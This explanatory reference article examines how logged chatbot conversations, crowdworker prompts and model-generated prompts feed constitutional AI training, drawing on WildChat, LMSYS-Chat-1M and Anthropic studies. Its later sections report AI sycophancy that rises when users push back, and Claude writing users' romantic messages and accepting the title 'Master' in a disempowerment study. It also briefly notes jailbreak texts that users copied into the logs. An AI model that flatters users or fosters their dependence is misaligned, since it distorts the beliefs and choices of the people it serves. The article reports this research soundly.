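# Logged conversations, crowdworker prompts and model-generated prompts as inputs to constitutional training

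## How prompts enter constitutional training

Constitutional training is a method for shaping the behavior of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer writes a constitution, a set of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." During training, a model writes answers, and a model also revises or judges them by these principles. Earlier methods used paid human raters for this work. The AI company Anthropic published the method in 2022 and still trains its Claude models with a descendant of it.

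Before training starts, the developer has to assemble a prompt set, a collection of user messages or partial conversations for the model to answer. A principle about medical advice has little effect if no prompt in the set touches on medicine. Prompts can come from three sources. Logged conversations are records of exchanges that real people had with a chatbot for their own purposes. Crowdworker prompts come from people whom a researcher pays or recruits to write them according to instructions. Model-generated prompts, also called synthetic prompts, come from a language model given examples or a description of what the developer wants.

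### One prompt through both stages

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to make a chatbot harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends an app.

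In the first stage, a critique request asks the model to identify ways in which that answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. A revision request then asks for a rewrite, and the model produces a warning against the idea. Each principle consists of one critique request and one revision request. The researchers wrote 16 principles, drew one at random at each step, and ran four rounds on every prompt. They then took a model that had so far only learned to predict text and trained it on the original questions paired with the revised answers, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

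The random draw of principles does not depend on the prompt. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision drops the advice and mentions food banks, and by the third, the answer includes a statement that theft is illegal and unethical. The fourth critique is that frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the last revision omits the law. One of the 16 principles concerns suitability for young children, and it was evidently drawn for this critique, though nothing in the question suggested that a child was asking.

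In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two answers, A and B, to the same wifi question. A separate feedback model receives the question, both answers and one principle, which the software draws at random from a second list of 16. A typical principle is to choose the less harmful answer. The researchers take the probabilities the feedback model assigns to replying "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one, so a pair might be labeled 0.8 to 0.2. These judgments are called AI feedback. Each red-team prompt (one that a worker or a model wrote to elicit a harmful answer) produces one comparison at this stage, so it is paired with one principle.

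The researchers used the comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot answered prompts, the preference model scored the answers, and training pushed the chatbot towards answers that scored well. The principles no longer appeared in this stage, so they could influence it only through the scores.

AI feedback covered harmlessness only. For helpfulness Bai and colleagues kept human judgments, so no principle ever touched those comparisons.

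### The 2022 prompt set

| Use in training | Kind of prompt | Human-written | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage and preference model | Red-team | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| First stage and preference model | Helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Added for reinforcement learning | Red-team | none | 491,142 |
| Added for reinforcement learning | Helpfulness | none | 474,300 |

Crowdworkers wrote all of the human-written prompts. The researchers generated the first batch of model-written prompts by showing a model a few examples and having it write more. Reinforcement learning used all the prompts in the table, about 1.28 million, of which a model wrote 86 percent. People wrote 23 percent of the 182,831 red-team prompts to which the researchers applied a principle directly. The published method does not use logged conversations with the public.

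This narrow set of prompts probably did not limit the 2022 experiment much. Bai and colleagues describe many of their 16 principles as quite similar to one another and concerned with harm in a general sense, so almost any question meant to elicit a harmful response is relevant to almost any of them. They also found that changing the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. A longer and more varied constitution needs a wider range of prompts.

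### When a principle gets no signal

Suppose the principle is "Choose the response that is most creative", the prompt is the wifi question, and responses A and B are both refusals. The feedback model still has to split its probability between them. If it rates them equally uncreative, each gets a label near 0.5, and the preference model learns nothing about creativity from the pair. If it rates one higher for its tone, the result is arguably worse, because a judgment about tone enters the data under a principle about creativity.

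Even a relevant principle can fail to distinguish between two responses. A rule against assisting crime applies to the wifi question, but it gives the feedback model no basis for choosing between two equally firm refusals.

Some simple bookkeeping makes the dependence on sources explicit. It is this reference's own and comes from no published paper. For a principle *p*:

**signal(p) = sum over sources s of: share(s) × raise(s, p) × draw(p) × differ(s, p)**

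Here *share* is the fraction of the prompt set that comes from the source, and *raise* is the fraction of that source's prompts that bring up the principle. *Draw* is the chance that the software picks the principle for a given comparison, which is one in 16 for the 2022 list. *Differ* is the chance that the two answers treat the principle differently when the prompt raises it. Because the terms are multiplied, a source contributes nothing if any of them is zero.

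Suppose, using invented rates, that a developer has 182,831 comparisons, each judged by one principle drawn at random from a constitution of 75, and that the two answers differ half the time. If 90 percent of the prompts raise a general principle about harm, that principle gets about 1,100 useful comparisons. If one prompt in a thousand raises a principle about accommodating disabled users, that principle gets about one. Replacing a tenth of the set with prompts from a source where half raise the disability principle would increase its count to about 60, without any change to the constitution.

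The formula counts opportunities and leaves out other factors. The feedback model may misread a principle. Principles also overlap, so a comparison made under one may teach something about another, and a model may generalise from broad principles to cases it never saw. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, cites some evidence of such generalisation from Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough for a relatively harmless assistant. Specific principles, which a narrow prompt set is most likely to miss, were still better at steering finer-grained behaviour.

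### Collective Constitutional AI

The problem came to light in a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, to find out what would happen if the public wrote the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, and the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

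To choose among these statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, they estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This method favours statements that both groups support, and it excluded one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. After merging duplicates and rewording the remaining statements as instructions, the team had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude.

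The researchers estimated that the two documents share roughly 50 percent of their concepts. The public document places more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more of it describes behaviour to encourage. Its principles include "Choose the response that is most creative" and others that favour asking the user for clarification, admitting to flaws, and being flexible towards people with disabilities. The Anthropic-written document focuses more on avoiding harm and offence, and has many principles against an AI that shows desires or seeks power.

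The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same: the pretraining data, the human judgments of helpfulness, the random seeds and the prompts. This is sound experimental design, since only the constitution can then explain a difference between the models. It also meant that the team applied the public's principles to harmlessness prompts that nobody had chosen with those principles in mind.

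The two models performed similarly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the public-constitution model scored 72.3 percent and the Anthropic-constitution model 72.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6 and 85.2. Human raters chatted with both models at once, and their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The Anthropic-constitution model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means it would win about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, but Anthropic's October 2023 blog post on the same experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported no significant difference.

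Anthropic described bias as the only difference its evaluations found, and called it clear but small. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the deciding facts, the public-constitution model scored as less biased in all nine categories, with one of the larger drops in disability status. The paper also reports that the model's answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

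Anthropic wrote in the blog post that reusing the prompts was "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. The team noticed this only when the research was too far along to change. The paper says more mildly that tailoring the harmful-prompt set to the public constitution might have produced more relevant pairs of answers, and it makes the same suggestion about the evaluations.

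It is hard to tell how much the mistake mattered. The two models could be similar because principles went unused in training, because the two constitutions agree on half their content, or because the tests do not measure what the principles are about. Comparing them with a third model trained on tailored prompts could separate these explanations, but the team did not do this. The team also had no direct measure of whether a model follows a given principle, a question that *C3AI* still listed as uninvestigated in 2025.

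Some of the principles that were less likely to take effect seem to have influenced the model anyway. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote questions to bring out differences. The public-constitution model declined a request for a very scary story about death, while the other model told one. Only the public constitution has a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". When a user called the weather "squirbly", the public-constitution model asked what the word meant, in line with the principle about clarification. These are selected examples, though, and the paper doesn't report how often such differences appeared. The lower disability bias is better evidence, but BBQ tests for stereotyping. The model could have learned to avoid stereotypes from bait prompts about prejudice, even if no prompts came from disabled users who needed clearer or more flexible answers.

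Another problem in the same project was that early versions of both models replied to "hey" by apologising for their previous inappropriate and harmful responses. Anthropic traced this to the large fraction of harmlessness data used to train the preference model, which rewarded harmless answers far more than helpful ones. It fixed the problem by giving that data less weight.

### What developers disclose

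Less is public about current practice than about practice in 2022. European Union rules now require developers to summarise their training data, and the template for these summaries has entries for user data and synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, confirms that the training data included prompts for reinforcement learning. It also lists synthetic data and user data. The user data consists of chats from users who send feedback or allow their chats to be used. On Claude.ai, the setting that allows this use has been on by default since September 2025, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic employees' use of internal models may also contribute data.

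OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly says that OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs. OpenAI also generates data with its own models and some third-party models, for purposes that may include safety and instruction following, and creates more data with vendors and experienced professionals. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* specifically mentions synthetic prompts, and says that synthetic data can fill in areas where other data is "sparse or imbalanced". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names users, human trainers and synthetic data in two sentences, without further detail.

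None of these documents gives the share of prompts that comes from each source. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades developers on openness, and its December 2025 *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic no points for disclosing the products its usage data comes from, the instructions its human data workers receive, or the sources and purposes of its synthetic data. Anthropic said the information about synthetic data is proprietary.

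In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution and explained that Claude itself uses the document to build training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. Because these prompts are based on the constitution, they should raise its values far more reliably than bait questions collected for another purpose. The new document also replaces the list of standalone principles with long explanations of what Anthropic wants and why. Training can therefore no longer pair a prompt with a principle drawn at random from a list, and Anthropic did not explain in the announcement what replaced this step.

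## Drawing prompts from logged conversations

Logged conversations show what people ask a chatbot when no researcher has told them to write prompts. Companies keep most of their logs private, but two large collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are public and contain about a million conversations each. Researchers made both by running a free chatbot and publishing what consenting visitors typed. Much of the evidence on what logs contain comes from these two collections, and most of the rest comes from Anthropic's studies of its own traffic.

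### The two public logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots that the researchers ran on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Between April 2023 and May 2024, anyone who accepted the terms could use them without an account. The service recorded each exchange separately, so the researchers joined 2.7 million exchanges into conversations by matching the text, IP addresses and browser details. They released 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, which roughly indicate the number of users. English accounts for 53 percent of the turns, Chinese for 13 percent and Russian for 12 percent. About 59 percent of the conversations consist of a single exchange, and 3.7 percent have more than ten.

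The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort a sample of 1,000 conversations by what people asked for. Based on the first message of the English conversations, 61.9 percent were requests for help with writing, including creative writing. Another 13.6 percent were for analysis or for explaining a decision, and coding, factual questions and mathematics each made up between 6 and 7 percent. The published categories don't include moral or personal questions, and a sample of 1,000 is too small to measure rare types of request.

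Many of the writing requests are for descriptions to paste into Midjourney, an image generator. *Clio* (2024), which applied Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations to WildChat, found that a large share of users wanted these. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed the same cluster on a map of topics in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat also had more creative writing, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had a cluster of chemistry questions.

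*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Visitors to the team's website, which offered 25 models, could chat with one model, pick two to compare, or compare two that the site chose at random and kept anonymous. The team published leaderboards to keep people interested, and part of the traffic came from people trying out models. *Clio* reports more prompts that test a chatbot's limits in this log than in Claude's own traffic.

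To identify the topics, Zheng and colleagues took 100,000 English conversations, dropped messages shorter than 32 or longer than 1,536 characters, and used an algorithm to sort the rest into 20 clusters of similar text. GPT-4 then summarised 100 typical messages from each cluster. Five clusters concern coding and software, and the researchers say these make up the majority of questions. Three cover unsafe topics. Two contain many copies of the same template, which scripts may have submitted in bulk. The other ten cover general knowledge, business, writing help and similar uses. With only 20 clusters, a few hundred moral dilemmas would be grouped with other messages that use similar words and would not show up as a separate topic.

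Estimates vary even for coding, which is comparatively easy to recognise. Zhao and colleagues put it at 6.7 percent of WildChat, *Clio* reports 15 to 25 percent across the two logs, and *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports 18.4 percent for a later WildChat release. The figures differ partly because Zhao and colleagues classified the task in the first message, while the 2025 study counted any conversation in which the chatbot's replies contained code.

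That later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025 and to newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). The public version has 3.2 million conversations in 76 languages. It leaves out another 1.54 million that were flagged as toxic, about a third of the total, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). This removes much of the material relevant to a constitution concerned with harm. The added conversations are also less useful than their number suggests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes after September 2024 that coincided with templated messages of the kind software sends, and it excludes the later data from its main analysis.

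### How many values questions the logs contain

A values question is a request that requires a normative choice to answer well, not just facts or skill. Estimates of how common such requests are range from about one in 760 conversations to nearly half.

The high figure comes from Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which used a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model classified 308,210 of them, or 44 percent, as subjective, meaning that Claude's answer required significant interpretation rather than relying mainly on facts. Human reviewers checked a sample and found the classification 94 percent accurate.

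The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the values in each subjective conversation, defining a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model arrives at a response. It identified Claude's values from cases where Claude endorsed something the user cared about, brought in a new consideration, or implied a priority by redirecting the request. If a user complains that a job doesn't match the role they were promised, and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". For users, the model recorded only values they stated outright. Someone who writes that a family reunion should strengthen family bonds gets the label "family bonds", but the model does not infer a concern for poorer relatives if the same person is weighing a nice resort against a modest campground.

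This yielded 3,307 distinct values from Claude's answers. The most common were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 percent of the subjective conversations, professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). Three quarters of the values, including filial piety and national security, each appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time. Users stated a value of their own in only 45 percent of the subjective conversations, or about a fifth of the original 700,000.

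Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, after filtering for unique users. A classifier selected the 37,657 conversations, about 6 percent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions. Three quarters of the selected conversations were about health, careers, relationships or money.

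Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, looked for conflicts among the 19 basic human values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. These values fall into four broad groups, including openness to change and conservation. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to screen 10,000 English first messages from WildChat, and it identified 92 (0.9 percent) as requests for personal advice. They counted an advice request as a value tension if at least two values from different groups were central to it. In an example from their test material, a festival organiser has to choose between holding an exciting water-sports show and protecting the seagrass bed it might damage.

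Twenty-three of the 92 advice requests met this definition, or a quarter of those requests and 0.23 percent of all the messages. With so few cases, the true share among advice requests could be anywhere from 17 to 35 percent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call their estimate conservative because they looked only at advice requests and only at first messages, and users who ask for a plan or a speech can face the same kind of conflict. They needed broad coverage of possible conflicts for their own experiments, so they had a model write 1,501 scenarios.

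The strictest search was for AllFaith, a benchmark that tests whether models mention religion when people ask everyday ethical questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) started from 837,989 WildChat conversations without a toxicity flag. Simple rules, such as looking for question marks, extracted about 1.2 million possible questions. One language model cut these to about 4,500, and a second cut them to about 1,100. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and unclear questions by hand and chose 205. They added 138 questions from other sources, asked 1,125 Americans where they would expect religion in an answer, and kept the 150 questions where models fell furthest short of those expectations, including 109 from WildChat.

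The filters excluded requests for practical advice that had no deeper moral side. They also excluded any question that named God, prayer or a particular religion, because the researchers wanted to know whether models would bring up religion unasked. The 1,100 figure is the best estimate of how many questions met the definition, because the researchers made the last cut partly for variety.

| Study | Material | What counted | Found | Share |
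|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 700,000 Claude conversations | The answer requires significant interpretation | 308,210 | 44% |
| Anthropic | About 639,000 Claude conversations | The user asks what to do in their own life | 37,657 | 6% |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 10,000 English first messages in WildChat | A request for advice in which central values conflict | 23 | 0.23% |
| Wingate and colleagues | 837,989 WildChat conversations | A serious personal or moral question where religion belongs in the answer but the user doesn't mention it | About 1,100 | 0.13% |

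Most of this spread comes from differing definitions. A request to make an email to a client sound warmer probably counts as subjective in the first study, since the wording is a matter of judgment, but it would not count in any of the others. The population matters too. Anthropic's guidance study and the first step of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's count both measure nearly the same thing, requests for personal advice, yet their rates differ by a factor of six. The Claude conversations are two to three years newer and come from different people, and Anthropic's classifier could use messages after the first.

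The *Values in the Wild* method also cannot detect a value that Claude left out of its answers. Wingate and colleagues tested 27 models and found that, in every category of question, the models mentioned religion less often than the survey participants expected. A principle about respecting faith may be relevant to a prompt about grief even if no current model's answer reflects it.

The right definition for assembling a prompt set depends on the principle. A principle about clarity can apply to almost any prompt, so an unfiltered log is enough, but a principle about what to do when a user's own values conflict needs the rare prompts that raise such a conflict. Suppose a developer used unfiltered WildChat first messages as the prompts in the earlier example, which had 182,831 comparisons and 75 principles drawn at random. About 420 of those prompts, or 0.23 percent, would contain a value tension.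 The software would pair the relevant principle with five or six of them, and if the two answers differ half the time, about three comparisons would be useful.

Supply is also limited. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, count 478,498 English conversations in WildChat. At the same rate, about 1,100 of those would open with a value tension, before removing duplicates.

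### Questions that take many turns to appear

Some values questions come up only after the first message. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for what they call disempowerment, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts in ways that do not fit their values. They measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript often doesn't show what the user did afterward.

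In one group of conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest. Over the course of 50 to more than 100 exchanges, Claude wrote complete messages, emojis included, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. In another group, users gave Claude titles such as "Master" and asked permission for basic decisions. Claude also called people toxic or narcissistic based only on the user's account, and told users what to do about the relationship.

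A prompt set made of first messages can't teach a model to distinguish a single request for help with a text message from the fortieth such request in a row. The single request is harmless, and a principle about respecting the user's autonomy gives little reason to treat it with caution. The same principle gives more reason for caution with the fortieth, which may be worded the same way.

Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's beliefs, occurred fewer than once in 1,000 conversations, though rates were substantially higher for topics such as relationships and lifestyle. A developer with a large chatbot can find severe cases in its own traffic. The public logs offer much less to search. Only about 38,000 WildChat conversations go beyond ten exchanges.

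Disagreement between the user and the chatbot also takes more than one turn. In its guidance study, Anthropic measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 percent where the user did not. Users pushed back most in conversations about relationships, a quarter of which contained sycophantic behaviour.

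Anthropic identified ways users pushed back in the logs, such as supplying large amounts of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed the constitution. The resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this data.

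### What the flagged messages consist of

Messages that a moderation tool has flagged are a narrow source of prompts for principles about harm. Zhao and colleagues report that 88.5 percent of the WildChat user turns flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool were sexual. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset's website, suggests that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration.

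LMSYS-Chat-1M is somewhat more mixed. Zheng and colleagues found 54,427 conversations with flagged content. Of these, 62 percent were sexual, 39 percent involved harassment (some were both), and only 863 conversations concerned self-harm. For training on a constitution that covers users in crisis, those 863 probably matter more than thousands of the others.

Much of the flagged material is also copied. Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks (texts meant to get a chatbot past its restrictions) that were already circulating online. The seven most prominent appear 9,845 times in total, and one of them was used 3,903 times by only 211 users. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M using the moderation flags and their own list of hostile phrases. Of the user messages that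 either method caught, 37.4 percent exactly repeated an earlier one. A developer who takes 10,000 such messages would therefore have about 6,300 different texts, many of them covered by the same few principles about sexual content and jailbreaks.

The flags also do not show whom a message is aimed at. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of messages that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate but their own list had missed. Only 8 percent were directed at the chatbot, and most of the rest requested offensive content, such as racist jokes. Training on a principle about staying calm with abusive users requires different prompts from training on a principle against writing hateful material, and a harassment flag picks up both kinds.

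### Turning a log into a prompt set

To use a log, a developer has to remove duplicates, drop scripted traffic, filter for values questions, keep enough context, and generate new answers. Any of these steps can discard the prompts the developer was looking for.

Duplicates are a large part of both logs. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counted repeated seven-word sequences in WildChat's opening messages and found one template in 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* applied a similar filter to WildChat-4.8M, which cut 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. The researchers had already removed 758,979 conversations that also appear in the earlier release, so a developer who joins the two releases would include those twice.

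Strict matching rules can also remove genuine questions. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reduced the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M from 777,000 conversations to 295,000. It removed opening messages that appeared more than three times or shared their first or last 25 characters with another. That rule would remove two questions that both began "What should I do about my" (25 characters), even if one was about a dying mother and the other about a noisy neighbour.

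*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a gentler method, grouping prompts by their first 100 characters and keeping up to five from each group. It also helps to count how many users sent a prompt, not just how many copies there are. If one IP address sends the same question 500 times, it is probably a script, but a question sent once each by 500 addresses may be a widely shared concern, and removing the copies hides how common it is. The count is not conclusive, because a jailbreak copied from a forum also arrives from many addresses.

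Scripted traffic is harder to recognise when the text varies. Software often sends a fixed introduction followed by new content, and filters detect the fixed part. But some people also write this way. A dyslexic user might begin every conversation with a paragraph asking for short sentences and plain words, and a filter would classify those prompts as scripted. Training on the principle about accommodating disabled users in the 2023 public constitution required this kind of prompt.

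Rules about length and privacy have similar side effects. Researchers often drop very short messages because they tend to be trivial, but a common minimum of 32 characters would exclude "Should I forgive my father?", which has 27. *FactBench* (2024) removed 30.9 percent of 516,771 English prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M because they contained anonymised text. People who ask about a relative or a colleague often use a name, so this rule probably affects personal questions most. Leaving a placeholder where the name was would preserve the question.

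If values questions are rare, even an accurate filter can select mostly irrelevant messages. Suppose that 23 of 10,000 messages contain a value tension, and a model classifies 94 percent of messages correctly, whether they contain one or not. It finds about 22 of the 23, but it also selects about 600 of the other messages, so fewer than 4 percent of its selections are right. This is why Wingate and colleagues needed several passes. Each extra pass can also discard good cases, so three filters that each keep 90 percent of them keep only 73 percent in total.

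The filtering model may also miss whole subjects. Wingate and colleagues warn that any topic the model does not connect with religion will drop out of the results. This risk is serious in their case because they used language models to find questions in which language models tend to overlook religion. To compensate, they asked faith-based partners for more questions. Some from Jewish contributors were about dress codes at work, which a secular reader might take for an employment matter.

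Filters can also wrongly exclude a message because of its form. The AllFaith filters kept only genuine questions and discarded commands. But a command such as "Write a message telling my sister I won't be at her wedding" raises questions about honesty and family that a good answer has to handle. In a log where most requests concern writing, a search restricted to questions will miss many such cases.

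Removing unclear messages causes a different kind of harm. Potts and Sudhof excluded WildChat conversations labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and the last group includes messages too ambiguous to categorise. That made sense for a study of where chatbots fail, but training on a principle that favours asking the user for clarification requires those ambiguous messages.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A developer who selects highly rated conversations and treats the logged answers as good examples would therefore teach the model to respond in ways that risk disempowering users.

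Many of the surviving questions, such as "Should I tell her?", make no sense without the earlier conversation. Wingate and colleagues told GPT-5 to make the smallest edit that would let each question stand alone without changing its scope. That suits a benchmark of short questions. For training, the developer can keep the earlier turns instead, which preserves the user's details, the pushback and how many requests came before. This also keeps the old chatbot's replies and more personal information.

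The logged replies are poor training material. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63 percent of them. Zheng and colleagues consider the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M valuable even though weak models wrote most of the answers, and they suggest regenerating those answers with other models, which constitutional training does anyway.

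A logged prompt can stop being useful once models answer it well. A question that GPT-3.5 handled badly in 2023 may get two good answers from a current model, which gives the feedback model little basis for preferring one. Anthropic makes its tests harder by having the new model continue a conversation in which an older Claude was already being sycophantic. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

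Long conversations are the hardest to update. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 WildChat prompts, they used only conversations with a single user message, because they could not assume that simulated user replies would be valid. A user's fifth message responds to the chatbot's fourth answer, so if that answer changes, the fifth message may no longer fit. If someone came to depend on Claude over 80 exchanges, a developer can have the new model write the last reply, but the other 79 replies, which allowed that dependence to develop, still come from the earlier model.

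## Checking whose conversations the logs hold

Even a carefully filtered log can come from an unusual set of people. The people whose conversations appear in a public log such as WildChat differ from the users of a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and both groups differ from the people affected by the assistant's answers. For example, if a landlord asks a chatbot to draft an eviction notice, the answer affects the tenant, who may never have used a chatbot.

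A random sample of a company's traffic represents the assistant's users, not the public. It might include a landlord's request, told from the landlord's side, but it could include a tenant's question about how long she can stay only if she used the same assistant. A claim that a log is representative therefore means little unless it names the population.

Most of the world's adults do not use ChatGPT. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimate that around 10 percent had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 1 billion.

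### Who typed into the public logs

Zhao and colleagues traced 21.6 percent of WildChat's IP addresses to the United States, 15.6 percent to Russia and 10.0 percent to China. Hong Kong, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and Canada follow, each with 1.9 to 4.6 percent. None of the nine places they list is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

OpenAI does not operate in Russia or China, and the VPN company Surfshark says that Hong Kong also lacks official access to ChatGPT. About 30 percent of WildChat's IP addresses therefore come from places that ChatGPT doesn't serve. Some of these people may have used WildChat to reach OpenAI's models for free. Their prompts add variety but make the log less representative of ChatGPT's customers.

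Because the WildChat chatbots ran on Hugging Face, Zhao and colleagues expect that most users had ties to the IT community, although they did not survey them. People also shared the link on several Reddit forums. Many people whose chats are in LMSYS-Chat-1M came to the site to compare models. English accounts for 78 percent of turns in that log, against 53 percent in WildChat. In a four-country study with the same main title as the OpenAI paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) judge that both logs lean towards technical users because people had to choose an unusual interface.

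WildChat records a country, a state and some browser details for each conversation, but not the user's age, gender or occupation. Researchers therefore have to infer who the users were by comparing what they asked with what people ask elsewhere.

### WildChat beside Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, using conversations from the English-language interface of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an assistant built into a search engine. The conversations ran from January to September 2024. They dropped everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months, so most of the remaining users were probably new.

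From these they drew one sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to describe the overall traffic. For a second sample, they picked about 250 users for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, and kept everything those users had typed in the study period. The second sample contained 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users.

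GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes and one of 30 subjects. The researchers then repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M, treating each IP address as a user and leaving out addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks.

Copilot users who were active on 26 or more days held more conversations per day and wrote more complex messages than those active on ten or fewer. They also asked more about programming and writing, and less about travel, shopping and the home. WildChat users, even those who had visited on only a few days, resembled these heavy Copilot users.

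| Subject (percent of conversations) | Copilot, 1–10 active days | Copilot, 26+ active days | WildChat, 1–10 active days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Home and car | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Law and politics | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Religion and philosophy | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

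Creative writing is six times as common among WildChat's light users as among Copilot's. The two groups hardly differ on law, politics, religion and philosophy, and the gap on health is modest. WildChat may therefore be less lopsided on subjects where values questions are likely than it is overall. However, a subject label doesn't show who asked or whether a conversation contains a values question.

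The researchers compared the full range of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. WildChat scored 0.28 against light Copilot users and 0.19 against heavy ones. For the users' purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the scores were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat is closer to the heavy users on both measures, though it doesn't match them closely.

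The Copilot data suggest that the early conversations of people who later became heavy users are not a good source of typical light users' prompts. Future heavy users already behaved differently from light users at the start, and individuals changed little afterwards. Traffic as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers brought different habits.

Hicke and Tomlinson also measured templated traffic in WildChat-4.8M, the later WildChat release. They call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations share its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39 percent of the release. The most common appears 200,698 times and is an instruction to play a character in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Removing the templated conversations cut the spikes in traffic after September 2024 by more than half, but the numbers of users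 and conversations were still implausibly high, so the researchers chose a cutoff date instead of a filter.

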